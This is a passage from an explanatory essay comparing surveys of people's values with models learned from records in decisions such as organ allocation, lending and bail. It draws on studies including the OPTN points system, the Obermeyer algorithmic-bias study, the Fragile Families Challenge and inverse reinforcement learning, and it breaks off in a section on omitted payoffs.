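# Asking people or learning from records: preference elicitation and data-driven models in AI decision-making

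## What is the difference between asking people and learning from records?

Preference elicitation means asking people questions designed to reveal what they value and how they trade one thing against another. The builders of a data-driven model fit it only to records of past cases, without asking anyone what the decision should aim for. Both methods are used in computer systems that help allocate organs, approve loans or choose treatments, and each leaves out information that the other might supply.

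In an invented case, a hospital has one donated kidney that would suit either of two patients. Ruth is 36, has waited three years and is raising two small children. Daniel is 59 and has waited seven years.

Suppose one team fits a model to a national register of past transplants. The register is a historical record of what hospitals knew about each patient, what they decided and what followed. Each recorded fact that the model can use, such as age or blood type, is a feature, and the recorded outcome it is trained to predict is the label. If the label is how long each transplanted kidney worked, the model might predict fifteen years for Ruth and nine for Daniel. If the label is who received the kidney, the model estimates which of the two a hospital would probably have picked in the past. Ruth's children can affect these results only if the register records them.

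Another team asks several hundred people to choose between two imaginary patients at a time, who differ in years waited and expected years of kidney function. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney allocation, describes pairwise comparisons like these as a popular way to elicit moral preferences for AI. From the answers, the team estimates weights, which are numbers for how much each consideration counts against the others. If people value a year of kidney function as much as a year of waiting, Ruth leads by six points to four. If they value it half as much, Daniel leads by four points to three, even though the medical facts are the same. The team still needs the predictions of fifteen and nine years of kidney function, which a survey about fairness cannot produce.

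Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built a working version of the second team's model for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked 100 online participants which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not. Participants listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore; for dependents, such as children, the counts were 18 and 5. The researchers kept only the three most popular categories, which excluded dependents. Another 289 participants then judged all 28 possible pairs of eight patient profiles. They chose one profile, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, in 94.0% of its comparisons, and another, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission, in 6.4%.

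The algorithm used the resulting weights only to break ties between matchings that gave the same number of transplants. In simulations, it still matched the favoured profile nearly twice as often as the least favoured one, while the overall share of matched pairs stayed at about 62%.

### Facts and values

How long a kidney will last in Ruth's body is a question of fact, even though nobody yet knows the answer, while how many years of waiting should offset a year of kidney function is a question of value. *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* (Hüllermeier, 2021) draws a closely related distinction between predictive and prescriptive models. A predictive model learns from pairs (x, y), where x describes a case and y is its outcome, by searching for the rule with the smallest expected error on new cases. This assumes that y exists regardless of what the model outputs,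 just as there will be weather tomorrow regardless of the forecast. A prescription has no such y, since a patient can have a true diagnosis but not a therapy that is true in the same sense.

Hüllermeier argues that the best therapy cannot serve as the true one, because nobody can observe which therapy was best. That would require seeing how the same patient fared under every alternative. Every row of a transplant register has this gap, since it records how a kidney did in the patient who received it but not how it would have done in the patient the hospital passed over.

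Past decisions don't serve as correct answers either. Hüllermeier calls them "presumably suboptimal" and likely to be biased toward the preferences of whoever made them. A model can reproduce them perfectly without showing whether people should have made them. Statistical decision theory therefore uses two separate inputs, the probability of each outcome and a utility for how good it would be. Changing the utilities can change the choice even when the probabilities stay the same, as happened with Ruth and Daniel.

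The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets organ allocation policy in the United States, has tried to separate the two in practice. In 2018 its board approved a plan called continuous distribution, which replaces rigid categories of patients with a single points score. According to the political scientist David Weimer, the design starts with five goals, including reducing deaths on the waiting list and improving long-term survival, then sets attributes that measure progress toward those goals, and then assigns weights. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, explains that the OPTN used clinical data to put blood type, antibodies and height on a common scale, since all three affect a patient's chance of finding a suitable lung. The OPTN surveyed people about how much that chance should count against medical urgency,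 because clinical data could not settle that question. In *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, an article from UNOS, which ran the OPTN under contract at the time, Alcorn describes the aim as a model "that allows us to distinguish clinical decisions from ethical ones".

The distinction between asking people and learning from records is less clear than it sounds. The lung exercise defined a successful transplant as survival for at least one year, and one participant objected that a year was not long enough. Choosing one year or five affects which patients score well, so it is more than a technical decision, and the answer cannot be derived from clinical data.

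### Stated and revealed preferences

People and records can each supply both facts and values. A surgeon can estimate how long a kidney will last, and an analyst can infer values from a record of choices. A preference that someone gives in answer to a question is called a stated preference, and one that an analyst infers from what someone did is called a revealed preference.

For lungs, the OPTN gathered both kinds of evidence. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) estimated the weights that best reproduced the order of the 6,466 ranked lists of candidates that the allocation computer had produced for adult donors in 2018. Proximity to the donor hospital carried 81% of the weight. Being about 143 nautical miles closer raised a candidate's score as much as 25 extra points on a 100-point scale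 of medical priority. Alcorn reports that when almost 200 people from the transplant community compared six attributes directly, the combined attribute of proximity and efficient placement of organs came last, with 10%.

Part of this gap is an artefact of comparing a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far to send a lung. Over less extreme distances, proximity still weighed the most, but far less than 81%. The record was also unusual because a computer applying written rules had ranked the candidates, so Stewart and colleagues recovered the priorities built into a policy rather than those of individual doctors. Even so, Alcorn told UNOS that the number shocked many people who worked under that policy, since they knew that distance mattered but had never seen a figure for it.

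### Where people enter

A human in the loop is a person whose judgement enters the system, either during its design or during a decision on a case. The phrase covers several jobs that have little in common.

Somebody has to choose the goal and the features, even for a model that learns only from records, because an engineer or a manager picks the label. For lung allocation, an OPTN committee chose the attributes before it consulted the wider community, whereas Freedman and colleagues let members of the public propose attributes.

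Analysts estimate weights from other people's answers to questions. The OPTN's exercises used the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compared two attributes at a time without considering a particular patient. They picked the more important attribute and rated the difference in importance from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme).

The weights a committee elicits do not fully determine who gets an organ, because people can also override the result in a single case. A transplant team may decline an organ, which then goes to the next candidate on the list. Staff may also depart from the list in ways the rules do not allow, which an OPTN notice, reprinted in The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025), calls allocation out of sequence. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reviewed this practice. According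 to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency told the OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution, the points system, until the OPTN had corrected the problems. Lungs had already moved to the points system in 2023, and out-of-sequence allocations of lungs increased afterwards. HRSA announced that the OPTN was inviting public comment on changes to the lung policy until July 3, 2026.

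Patients, the people affected, can also speak for themselves. They can fill in the OPTN's survey to give an opinion about a policy for everyone, but an average of survey answers can't replace a patient's decision about her own body, such as turning down a particular lung.

### Whose preferences

The results of asking people therefore depend on whether they are experts, members of the public or those who will live with the decision. The old lung score gave two-thirds of its weight to a patient's urgency on the waiting list and one-third to expected survival after a transplant. In Alcorn's results, transplant hospital professionals came closest to that formula, giving 56% to urgency and 44% to survival. The general public nearly reversed it, giving 36% to urgency and 64% to survival.

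Whoever combines the answers must also decide how much each group counts. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports 431 participants, of whom 65% were transplant hospital professionals, 10% patients and 1% members of the general public or others. A plain average leans toward the professionals, as Larkin acknowledges. The report also gives a version in which all six groups count equally. That version isn't neutral either, because 1% of 431 is about four people, and each of them counts dozens of times as much as a hospital professional.

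*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) doesn't use a single set of weights. Its method estimates how preferences vary across people and draws weights from that distribution each time the algorithm matches patients, so minority views sometimes determine the result. The paper leaves open whom to survey. Freedman and colleagues used online workers only to demonstrate the method, and would want doctors, patients and policy-makers involved before anyone used it on real patients. They also doubt that medical training helps much in judging how much a patient's children should count. Doctors' expertise in prognosis is factual and may not help them choose the weights.

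### A short history

The earliest medical AI relied on asking experts. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers built expert systems, which apply if-then rules to a store of specialist knowledge. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* traces the idea to Edward Feigenbaum, who wanted to model how scientists reason and whose DENDRAL program worked out molecular structures from laboratory measurements. MYCIN identified infections and proposed antibiotics, and CASNET advised on glaucoma. Many of these systems could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion so that a clinician could check it, but *Interval Coded Scoring* notes that the rules were often incomplete. Experts mostly supplied facts, such as which signs point to which disease and which drug works against it.

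In decision analysis, which grew out of statistics and operations research, analysts also asked about values. They asked a decision-maker how likely each outcome was and how much it mattered, then worked out which option followed from the answers. The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980, is one such method. The OPTN applied it to lung allocation four decades later.

With machine learning, engineers had a program find patterns in records of labelled cases instead of writing down an expert's rules. One reason for doing so, given in *CDSS-RM*, a paper on clinical decision support, is that experts' rules can fail when a disease is rare or appears in an unusual form, while a very large clinical dataset may contain enough such cases to learn from. The paper treats rules and data as complementary.

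Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, learns from comparisons, which can come from a survey or a record. In one of Hüllermeier's examples, if one job candidate succeeded and another failed, a learning algorithm can treat that as a preference for the one who succeeded. Some recent systems use these newer tools to learn from experts again. A thesis from Delft, *A new approach to artificial intelligence for decision support*, tests one such system in a neonatal intensive care unit in Groningen. The system uses a choice model, a statistical model of how people pick between options, to estimate the weights behind specialists' judgements rather than asking the specialists to state their rules.

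### What each side claims

Supporters of learning from records argue that what people did and what happened as a result are better evidence than what people say about hypothetical cases. Records cover far more cases than any survey and can contain patterns that no expert would think to mention.

Advocates of asking people argue that records contain only what someone chose to store about the decisions institutions happened to make. More records of this kind improve predictions, but they cannot determine what a decision should aim for. They argue that this requires asking people, including those who will bear the consequences, who have a claim to be included.

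## What do records leave out about people's circumstances?

Records of past cases can misdescribe a person's circumstances in three ways. A relevant fact may be missing, the recorded outcome may be only a proxy for the one that matters, or an earlier decision may have prevented anyone from observing an outcome. Asking people helps with all three problems, but much more with some than with others.

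### Unrecorded features

A model makes the same prediction for everyone whose recorded features are the same. Suppose Ruth lives with her sister, who makes sure she takes the drugs that stop her body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. This help could add years to the life of the kidney. If the register doesn't record help at home, the model will predict fifteen years for both Ruth and an otherwise identical woman who lives alone. A clinic could discover the difference by asking one question, but the answer would be of little use to the model unless someone had asked past patients the same question and recorded their answers.

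A missing fact does more damage when it affects some groups more than others. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of a model that predicts health needs without any data on access to health care. Its builders need to work out how ethnicity affects access and how access affects the costs they can see. They can't do this from the data alone, because many causal explanations fit the same dataset. Kusner and Loftus recommend working with social scientists, including qualitative researchers, to identify influential unmeasured variables, and developing algorithms with the people they are likely to affect.

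Deleting a sensitive feature doesn't remove its influence. A parole algorithm without data on ethnicity may still use the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing.

### Proxy labels

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme,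 and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The programme was meant for people with serious health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending as a proxy for need. Because Obermeyer and colleagues also had diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, they could compare the algorithm's scores with both patients' spending and their health.

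The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the score badly understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, and at any given score Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure. This was because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, jobs and childcare, as well as discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

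To see how this affected the programme, they ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That widely quoted figure describes a hypothetical algorithm with no racial gap in health at a given score. The change was smaller across three models that the team trained to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

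All three models did reasonably well at predicting one another's outcomes, so accuracy alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one. The choice depends on whether the programme exists to save money, prevent emergencies or treat the sickest people, and a developer cannot learn that from claims data.

Doctors saw extra information about the patients referred to them and could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

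After seeing the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. By their measure, the new label cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The records already contained a better label, so nobody had to interview patients. But a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones. If some patients rarely see a doctor, asking them about their symptoms might reveal illnesses that changing the label would not.

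### Selective labels

Records often lack outcomes for some people because of a decision someone made about them. Suppose 100 people apply to a bank for loans. The bank lends to 60 of them and 54 repay. The record shows a repayment rate of 90%, but no repayment outcome for the other 40. If the bank had lent to all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 54%, if none of those 40 repaid, to 94%, if all of them did. A bank with 100,000 applicants and the same proportions would face the same range, so collecting more records of this kind would not narrow it.

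Loan records show repayment only for applicants who were approved, and statisticians call such outcomes selective labels. An analyst can assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as borrowers with the same recorded features. This is reasonable if loan officers relied only on those features. But an officer may have turned someone down after an alarming conversation that she never wrote up, in which case the refused applicants are worse risks than their records suggest. If she refused people out of prejudice, they may be better risks than the borrowers she approved.

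The same problem arises when judges decide whom to release before trial, since a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that replacing judges with a machine learning model in bail decisions could reduce detention by 40% without increasing crime. Any such estimate depends on how the people judges detained would have behaved if released.

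Asking helps to some extent. The loan officer can explain why she refused someone, which recovers a missing feature, and the applicant can say whether he borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Neither can report the outcome of a loan the bank never made. To learn that, the bank would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 10 of the 40 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 6 repaid, it could estimate that 24 of the 40 would have done so, giving an overall repayment rate of 78%. The estimate would be rough, and four of the ten loans would go unpaid. A court or a transplant programme has far less freedom to experiment this way.

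Even the outcomes the bank observes can depend on circumstances it doesn't record. Kusner and Loftus point out that discriminatory employers may be less likely to hire someone with a disability, which makes it harder for that person to repay a loan. If the person defaulted, the bank's record would be accurate but would leave out the earlier job rejections.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

These mechanisms explain how information goes missing, but not how much the missing information matters. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well researchers could predict people's lives from an unusually detailed record. The data came from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had questioned mothers,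 fathers, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and observed their homes. Unlike a bank's files, this record was made by researchers who asked people about their circumstances, although with a fixed set of questions.

The organisers released 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. They withheld genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. For half of the families, they also released six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. 160 teams built models from the data in 2017, and the organisers tested the models on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

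They scored each set of predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For grades, the exact figure was 0.19. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error, taken as the square root of the average squared error, was only 10% smaller than if the team had guessed the average grade for every child. With a score of 0.05, the improvement is less than 3%.

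The organisers also built a simple benchmark with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best models, many of which used thousands of variables, were only slightly better than this benchmark, which beat many of the 160 submissions.

The teams used different techniques but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The error depended much more on the family than on the method. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were large for families that experienced the event and small for those that did not. An agency hoping to prevent evictions would need to find the families that the models tended to miss.

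Salganik and colleagues note that the result covers six outcomes from one study of a particular group of people. It also reflects the methods of 2017. Still, it is strong evidence that having many variables doesn't guarantee a good description of someone's situation. Because 160 teams tried, one team's mistakes are unlikely to explain the low scores.

### What the interviews uncovered

To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families, including both the children, who were now young adults, and their caregivers. They focused on the children's grades, which ran from 1.00 to 4.00. They chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. Two researchers conducted each interview. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction, to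 avoid steering the conversation toward an explanation. The second researcher knew both and asked follow-up questions at the end.

Lola (all names are pseudonyms) had a grade average of 3.75, but the model predicted 3.04. When she was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school, and later they converted their basement so she and her mother could move in. The survey had not recorded this network of help.

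The researchers asked Hennessey the right question but gave her too few answers to choose from. At age 9, when asked how close she felt to her mother, she chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model could not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant. It predicted grades of 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

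Charles went to school online and mostly did well when he worked upstairs in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. During the one term that the survey measured, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, lost her father unexpectedly after the last survey used for the predictions. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of high school.

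These explanations are plausible, but the interviews can't show that they are correct. People were looking back over several years and already knew how things had turned out. Plenty of children with a kind neighbour may still get poor grades, and nobody turned the interviews into new variables to test whether they improved the predictions. Lundberg and colleagues also report that they did not find a small set of extra questions that would have helped much. The important details varied too much from one child to the next. One boy had a wealthy family from another state as mentors, while another was interested in fitness and had a landlord who built a gym in the basement for him. Either detail would be hard to anticipate when writing a questionnaire, but both came up when someone asked about the boys' lives.

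### Two kinds of error

Lundberg and colleagues use a standard piece of statistics to separate what the models lacked from what they had failed to learn. Let X be a person's recorded features, Y the outcome and f(X) the model's prediction. The average squared error is then the sum of two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first part is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical recorded features. The second is the learning error, the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. These two parts add up to the whole error because the differences from the average cancel out within each group.

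Suppose only two children share the same record, and their grades turn out to be 3.5 and 2.5, an average of 3.0. A model that predicts 2.8 for both has squared errors of 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.29. Of this, 0.25 is irreducible error, because each child's grade is half a point from the average, and 0.04 is learning error, because the prediction is 0.2 below the average. A perfect model would predict 3.0 for both children and still be off by half a point for each.

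More cases reduce only the learning error. Researchers may be able to reduce the irreducible error by adding features, but that makes learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Cutting the list to 1,000 variables and considering them only singly and in pairs would still leave 500,500 quantities to estimate from data on 2,121 children. Experts could help if they knew which few variables matter, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone knows this about the course of people's lives.

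The word "irreducible" can mislead here, because the error is irreducible only for a given set of features and a given outcome. Different questions at age 9 might have distinguished Lola and Hennessey from children who looked the same on paper, so better questions could reduce the part of the error that comes from what the survey omitted. But they would help a model only if researchers also asked enough other children the same questions for it to learn how the answers relate to the outcome. A person who hears Lola's story can take it into account without such a dataset. A later section discusses whether people use what they hear well.

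Neither the survey nor an interview at age 9 could have revealed that Bella's father would die or that Charles would spend a term in the basement. Asking again at 14 might have picked up the death, but that would be a later prediction over a shorter period, and something else could still happen before the outcome. Similarly, talking to a kidney patient on the day of the offer can reveal what has changed since the last entry in the register, but not an infection that she will catch next year.

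The Challenge doesn't establish how much of the error was irreducible and how much came from what the teams failed to learn. Their similar predictions would be expected if most of it was irreducible. However, all the teams learned from the same 2,121 children, so they may also have failed to learn the same things.

### Does richer data close the gap?

One reply to the Challenge is that its data were too thin. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) cites its result and argues that more detailed records give a different picture. The researchers used Danish national registers, which cover about six million people and include day-by-day entries on health, work, income and addresses from 2008 to 2015. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It first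 learns patterns in these sequences by filling in hidden entries and judging whether events are in the right order. The researchers then train it to predict a particular outcome.

The researchers tested whether life2vec could predict who would die in the four years after January 1, 2016, among people aged 30 to 55. Death is rare at these ages, so a model could be right about almost everyone by predicting that they would all survive. The researchers therefore used a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% above the best existing method they tested. It performed better for people with more health events in their records, which suggests that deaths are harder to predict among people who have little contact with doctors. Some people had emigrated or disappeared from the registers, so the researchers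 had to adjust both the training and the score for their unknown outcomes.

This is a real improvement, but it doesn't overturn the Challenge's result. Savcisens and colleagues predicted a different outcome in a different country, and nobody has run life2vec on the American families. The scores are also closer than they look. The Matthews coefficient is a correlation between predicted and actual categories, and squaring 0.41 gives about 0.17, close to the best Challenge scores. The conversion is crude because the two measures treat rare events differently, but it shows that 0.41 still leaves much unexplained.

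Life2vec also predicted people's answers to four personality questions, such as whether they usually feel cheerful and optimistic. It scored higher than a simpler neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. To train it for this, the researchers needed personality questionnaire answers from a panel of Danes, so the registers could replace the questionnaire only after some people had completed it.

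More recently, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to do without millions of cases. In *LifeSentence*, they further trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the lives of about 65,000 people in a long-running German household survey. They wrote each life event as a short description so that the model could use what it had already learned from text about, say, apprenticeships and vocational certificates. This approach can reduce the learning error by drawing on knowledge from outside the dataset. Lundberg and colleagues had doubted that experts could supply such knowledge.

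Given someone's history up to a random point, LifeSentence identified the type of the next event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a widely used machine learning method. It was much better at timing, getting both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, against 15.0% for XGBoost. When the next event was death, LifeSentence predicted it 29.8% of the time, against 10.3%. It was less accurate for people in their twenties, when jobs, partners and homes change quickly. Predicting the next event is a different task from predicting a child's grades six years ahead, and Lundberg and colleagues, who were pessimistic about prediction, had expected that very short horizons might be an exception.

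Liu and colleagues report that LifeSentence generates life histories that reproduce the gender wage gap and the fall in women's earnings after they have children, although no one trained it to do so. To a sociologist, this suggests that the model has learned how German society works. But a bank that used such income forecasts to set loan limits could offer women less because of how employers have treated mothers in the past, and more accurate forecasts would not prevent that.

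## Can people's values be read off their past choices?

Even a complete record of people's circumstances would not settle what a decision about them should aim for. Many economists would look for the aim in the record too, by inferring people's values from their past choices. Whether this works depends on things the choices alone don't reveal, such as how well people chose and what other options they had.

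### The case for revealed preference

In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines someone who talks at length about composers and concertos but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Economists tend to trust the listening history over the talk. People can say they would pay more for healthy food without having to spend the money, and those who say they want independent bookshops may still order their books online.

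On the strictest version of this view, an observer can deduce people's preferences from their actions. In the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, for example, a man who spends five dollars on a shirt shows that he preferred buying it to any other use he could have found for the money.

Supporters also point to the size of the record. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reports that American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release defendants before trial. Each judge has a real defendant to deal with, whereas someone who answers a survey about bail doesn't have to live with the result.

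In economic theory, a purchase reveals a preference only over alternatives the buyer could have afforded. Suppose a shopper buys a basket of goods x at prices p. If p·x ≥ p·y, she could have afforded basket y instead, so she has revealed a preference for x over y. If she later buys y when x would have cost less, no stable ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases. Critics complained that this test gave only vague predictions about people who passed it and didn't explain why others failed. In a lecture published by the IFS, a British economic research institute, Richard Blundell argued that newer methods had answered both complaints. They put tight bounds on how demand will respond to a price change, and they describe how tastes have shifted when choices are inconsistent.

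Consistent choices are a weak guide to what someone wants, because a smoker who is desperate to quit may still buy a packet every morning.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists have their own version of revealed preference, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number for how good each action is in each situation, and a program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 gave two reasons for studying it: to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a goal to pursue. A goal is usually shorter to describe than a list of actions, and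 it can apply in new places. Engineers have inferred rewards from how people drive and used them to steer self-driving cars on roads that were new to the cars.

The method needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. A common one is that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, so that the probability of choosing an option a is

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b))

where u(a) is the value of the option, the sum runs over all the options b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose Maria can have cake or fruit after lunch and takes the cake nine days out of ten. The formula then gives β × [u(cake) − u(fruit)] = ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, cake is worth 2.2 units more to her than fruit. If β is −1, fruit is worth 2.2 units more and she tends to take whatever she likes less. Her lunches fit both equally well. Analysts assume that β is positive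 because a negative value seems absurd, but the data don't rule it out.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and any pair for which p(R) = π explains it.

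When Maria takes a slice of cake, she may want it and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to avoid it but be bad at acting on that wish. Or she may have no goal and take cake out of habit whenever it is there. All three explanations predict the same choice, but someone trying to help her would offer cake in the first case, hide it in the second, and have no wish of hers to go by in the third.

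Watching Maria for longer doesn't show which of the three accounts is right. All three still fit even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Unless the observer assumes something about her rationality, any reward function is compatible with her behaviour. Whatever the observer then does on her behalf, the loss under some possible goal is at least half the worst possible loss.

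When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair, (p, R), by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The perverse account of Maria adds little more than two minus signs. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does and is about as simple. The habit account requires only a description of the behaviour itself.

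A realistic account of Maria would probably be longer, because it has to specify when she makes mistakes and how large they are. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate accounts are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, citing evidence about human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them.

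### What breaks the tie

The obvious remedy is to ask Maria whether she was trying to avoid sugar. If she says yes and regrets the cake, most people would conclude that she made a mistake by her own standards. But an answer is behaviour too, and a sceptic could claim that she always says the opposite of what she wants. Asking works because we assume that people mostly mean what they say, even though their answers can shift with the wording of a question. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because we can't derive them from observation alone. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must already share many of these assumptions.

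Asking about beliefs can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's poker examples, Alice has a strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his manner that his hand is even better. She makes the same call in both cases, although her goals and beliefs are reversed. Asking her who she expected to win would distinguish the two cases, if she answered honestly.

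Researchers can also build a specific human bias into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers people's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. If Maria orders fruit for next week but takes cake when the trolley arrives, such a model can attribute the cake to impatience. This assumes that her earlier choice is the better guide to what she wants, which someone who admires spontaneity might dispute.

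Defenders of learning from behaviour reply that modest assumptions about rationality are often enough. Nobody tries to infer goals without any, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal ones, with enough data, will be enough. How safe the assumptions are depends on who is choosing. They are safe for the computer that ranked lung candidates, because it had no lapses of will. It is plausible that an experienced driver chooses almost optimally, but treating a smoker that way assumes that smoking reflects the smoker's values, which is the very thing in question.

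If the person does choose well, mathematicians can say how much ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential", a number Φ attached to each situation. Any reward of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)]

leads to the same behaviour as r, where s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the situation that follows and γ the discount on future rewards. Ignoring discounting, suppose a driver gains ten points on entering the town centre and loses them on leaving or at the end of the trip. The extra points cancel out on every route, so his choice of route can't reveal whether they exist. Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the value of one option, such as doing nothing. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a wider class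 of problems and adds that behaviour can't identify the reward for situations and actions that never occur.

The exact reward is unnecessary for many purposes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that observing someone in sufficiently different environments guarantees that the inferred reward will work in a new one, even if it isn't fully identified. Where several people respond to one another, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that preserves their strategic behaviour, though even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies. All these results assume that the people observed choose optimally or nearly so. They greatly reduce the ambiguity for a good driver, but they can't be used to determine whether Maria wanted the cake, because she may not have chosen well.

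### Omitted payoffs

Professional decision-makers pose a similar problem, because they may have aims that an analyst has left out. Suppose a judge can release one of two defendants. One has a 30% chance of missing her court date and is the only carer of her two children. The other has a 20% chance and no dependants. The judge releases the mother. If the analyst counts only missed court dates, this is an error, and an algorithm that released the other defendant would look better than the judge. But the judge may have predicted both risks correctly and released the mother to protect her children.

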